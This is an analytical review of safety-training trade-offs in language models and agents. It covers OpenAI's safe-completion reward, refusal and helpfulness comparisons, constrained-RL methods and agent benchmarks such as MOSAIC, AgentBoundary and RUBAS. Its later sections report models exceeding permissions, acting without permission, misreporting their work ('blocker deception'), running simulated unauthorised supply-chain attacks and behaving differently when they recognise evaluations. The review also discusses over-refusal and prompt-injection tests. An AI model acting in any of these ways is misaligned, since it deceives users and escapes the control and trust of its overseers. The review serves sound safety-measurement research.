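OpenAI changed the training objective for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained either to comply or to refuse are too sensitive to how a request sounds. They used two wordings to ask o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same details about the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework material from a distance. It answered in full when the question read like a technical specification, and refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

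Safe-completion training grades the answer instead of the request. For safety-related prompts, the reward in the reinforcement learning stage is

$$r = h \times s$$

where $s$ runs from 0 for a severe violation of the content policy to 1 for full compliance, and $h$ is helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing what the user asked, or indirect, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

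This is not constrained RLHF, because it sets no limit on average harm and has no multiplier to adjust. Writing harm as $c = 1 - s$ makes the two easier to compare:

$$r = h - h\,c$$

The reward multiplies an answer's helpfulness by its compliance score $s$, so the same violation lowers the reward more for a detailed answer than for a vague one. The product is computed for each response, which avoids the averaging problem in Safe RLHF. Unlike in the average-cost objective, additional safety no longer raises the reward once a response complies fully ($s = 1$).

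Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as being helpful while strictly following the policy, but because they multiply helpfulness ($h$) by safety ($s$), greater helpfulness can outweigh a minor violation. A very helpful answer with a minor violation ($h = 1$, $s = 0.7$) scores 0.7, while a less helpful but fully compliant answer ($h = 0.6$, $s = 1$) scores 0.6.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training, using a setup similar to that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. They sampled four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a reasoning model grade the answers. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, its safe answers scored slightly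 higher on benign and dual-use prompts and more than 1 point higher on malicious ones.

The grading scale explains some of the large gain on malicious prompts. A bare refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2 and useful alternatives score 3. A model can therefore gain 1 or 2 points by refusing more constructively, without giving the user any more of what they asked for. Kim and colleagues' annotators, who ignored safety when they judged helpfulness, would have labelled many of these answers unhelpful.

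Yuan and colleagues also had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers used their own judgement of safety and never saw OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| | Safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
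| | GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion training) | 90% | 56% |

The safe-completion model won about 64% of the helpfulness comparisons in each pair, excluding ties. GPT-5 and o3 differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the effect of training.

Human raters scored the safe-completion model higher than the refusal-trained one on both helpfulness and safety, so the refusal-trained model was not on the Pareto frontier, and some of its loss in helpfulness was unnecessary. We don't know how much helpfulness the safe-completion model still loses, because Yuan and colleagues didn't test a version without safety training.

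The controlled comparison also doesn't show that the new reward caused the whole gain. In the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, the safe-completion model learned to choose between a full answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives, while the refusal-trained model learned only to comply or refuse. OpenAI had also loosened its policy on illicit behaviour to allow general information that doesn't materially help someone do harm, and the paper doesn't make clear which policy the refusal-trained model learned.

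Counting unsafe answers can miss a change in how dangerous they are. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, Yuan and colleagues' grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe.

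### When different harms move in opposite directions

Recent OpenAI models do long tasks with files, browsers and code, so they can go wrong in ways other than giving a harmful answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one section on safe completions, which includes a test for agents, and separate sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users.

In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports testing whether models would exceed their permissions when given difficult or impossible tasks. Without the safeguards used in production, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take destructive or otherwise misaligned actions in realistic browsing and office settings. But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely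 than Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks on software supply chains. A developer who relied on only one of these tests could conclude that the model had become much safer or more dangerous, depending on the test.

OpenAI then shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It was less "lazy" on difficult tasks, but it sometimes continued without asking permission and failed to report accurately what it had done. Mint describes the choice as between a more persistent model and one that stays within its authority. This is a trade-off between usefulness and safety, but OpenAI chose to delay the release, so the decision doesn't show how much task performance would be lost by making the model safer.

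GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks and fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. In two other tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work. Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex* gives the example of a missing file the model was supposed to edit. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reduced the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on this behaviour, which it calls "blocker deception".

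Combining these problems into a single cost could hide the deterioration. In an invented example, improper actions fall from 10% of tasks to 4%, while unreported obstacles rise from 5% to 9%. The total falls from 15% to 13%, so the new model would meet a combined limit of 14% that the old model exceeded. If each problem had its own limit of 7%, the new model would exceed the limit on unreported obstacles. Girgis and colleagues give each constraint its own threshold and multiplier, so a rising cost can dominate the policy update even when the others are low.

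Separate costs help only if the tests measure ordinary behaviour. The system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz argues that tests will become more misleading over time, so similar alignment scores mean that developers are losing ground. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the measured cost will be too low, and safety will seem to require giving up less helpfulness than it does.

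These comparisons are between successive products, which differ in much more than their safety training. They can show a change in the pattern of failures, but not how much any one safety measure reduced helpfulness.

### Measuring safety in tool-using agents

An agent's risks add up over many steps. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake, about 5% of 50-step tasks will contain at least one. At 1% per step, the figure is 39%. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) point out that a single wrong step, such as entering a password, can do irreversible harm.

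Agarwal and colleagues' method, MOSAIC, trains agents to make safety decisions explicitly, though it isn't a form of constrained RLHF. On three model families, they report up to 50% less harmful behaviour, with performance on harmless tasks preserved or improved. They also report over 20% more refusals of harmful tasks in prompt-injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. Like many of the chatbot results, these don't include a comparison with the same agents given task training alone.

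Agents also fail for ordinary reasons, and these failures can look like effects of safety measures. *AgentBoundary* (2026) separates the two kinds of failure by scoring task success, unsafe behaviour and over-refusal independently. It counts an unfinished task as over-refusal only if the record of the agent's actions shows that the agent misjudged something as unsafe or forbidden. A similar rule would help in interpreting results for robots such as Doggo, whose low return seems to come largely from failed learning.

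The opposite error is to count rule-breaking as success. Suppose an unconstrained agent completes 70% of its tasks, 50% within the rules and 20% by breaking one, while a constrained agent completes 55%, all within the rules (these figures are also invented). Total success falls by 15 points, but *safe* success rises from 50% to 55%. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) uses this distinction in experiments where a second system checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. The checks intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, but the agents often ran out of turns before finding an acceptable alternative.

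That loss comes from run-time checks, not from training, and it can grow with the length of the task. If a checker wrongly blocks 2% of acceptable steps, 64% of 50-step tasks will have at least one false alarm. An agent that recovers well may lose only a little time, while one that doesn't may fail the task.

Training can fail more severely. *RUBAS* (2026) used GRPO with rewards based on written safety criteria to train three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. It labels a run degenerate if accuracy on a standard test of tool use falls below 0.5% and the model mostly repeats text or fails to call tools. It then repeats the training twice with new random seeds and reports the failure only if all three runs fail. If each run had an independent 50% chance of failing, this procedure would report a failure only one time in eight. It avoids judging a method by one unlucky run, but it can make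 safety training look more reliable than it is.

### Agents trained under explicit cost limits

Researchers have started to train language-model agents with Lagrange multipliers, although the constraint often limits spending instead of harm. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) applies the method to customer service, where an agent can please customers by offering too much compensation. The objective rewards good service and limits average compensation. To keep the multiplier from overshooting, the training uses the PID control that Stooke and colleagues introduced for simulated robots.

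*SafeDojo* (2026) applies constrained GRPO to robots controlled by models that turn images and language into actions. The policy trains in a learned world model, which predicts the results of the policy's actions, so it can make its mistakes in simulation. As in Safe RLHF, the cost is then an estimate that the policy could learn to exploit.

The most useful design for measuring a trade-off is in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026). Each task comes with a spending budget $b$, and training limits how often the agent may exceed it:

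$$P(\text{spending} > b \mid \text{budget } b) \le \delta$$

Each budget has its own multiplier, which rises when the agent overspends on more than a share $\delta$ of tasks and falls when it overspends on fewer. A task that finishes well under budget can't offset one that goes over, because the constraint counts violations instead of averaging the amounts spent. Separate multipliers also keep the penalty on frequent overspending under tight budgets, even if the agent rarely overspends under generous ones.

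It isn't clear whether anyone has published a full curve of task success against safety violations for a tool-using language model. A budget-aware agent could provide one if its budget were the amount of harm allowed. Researchers could run the same trained agent under a series of budgets and record safe successes, violations and unjustified refusals at each. They would also need an unconstrained agent as a baseline. For the most serious violations, such as deleting a user's files, the budget should be zero in every constrained run.
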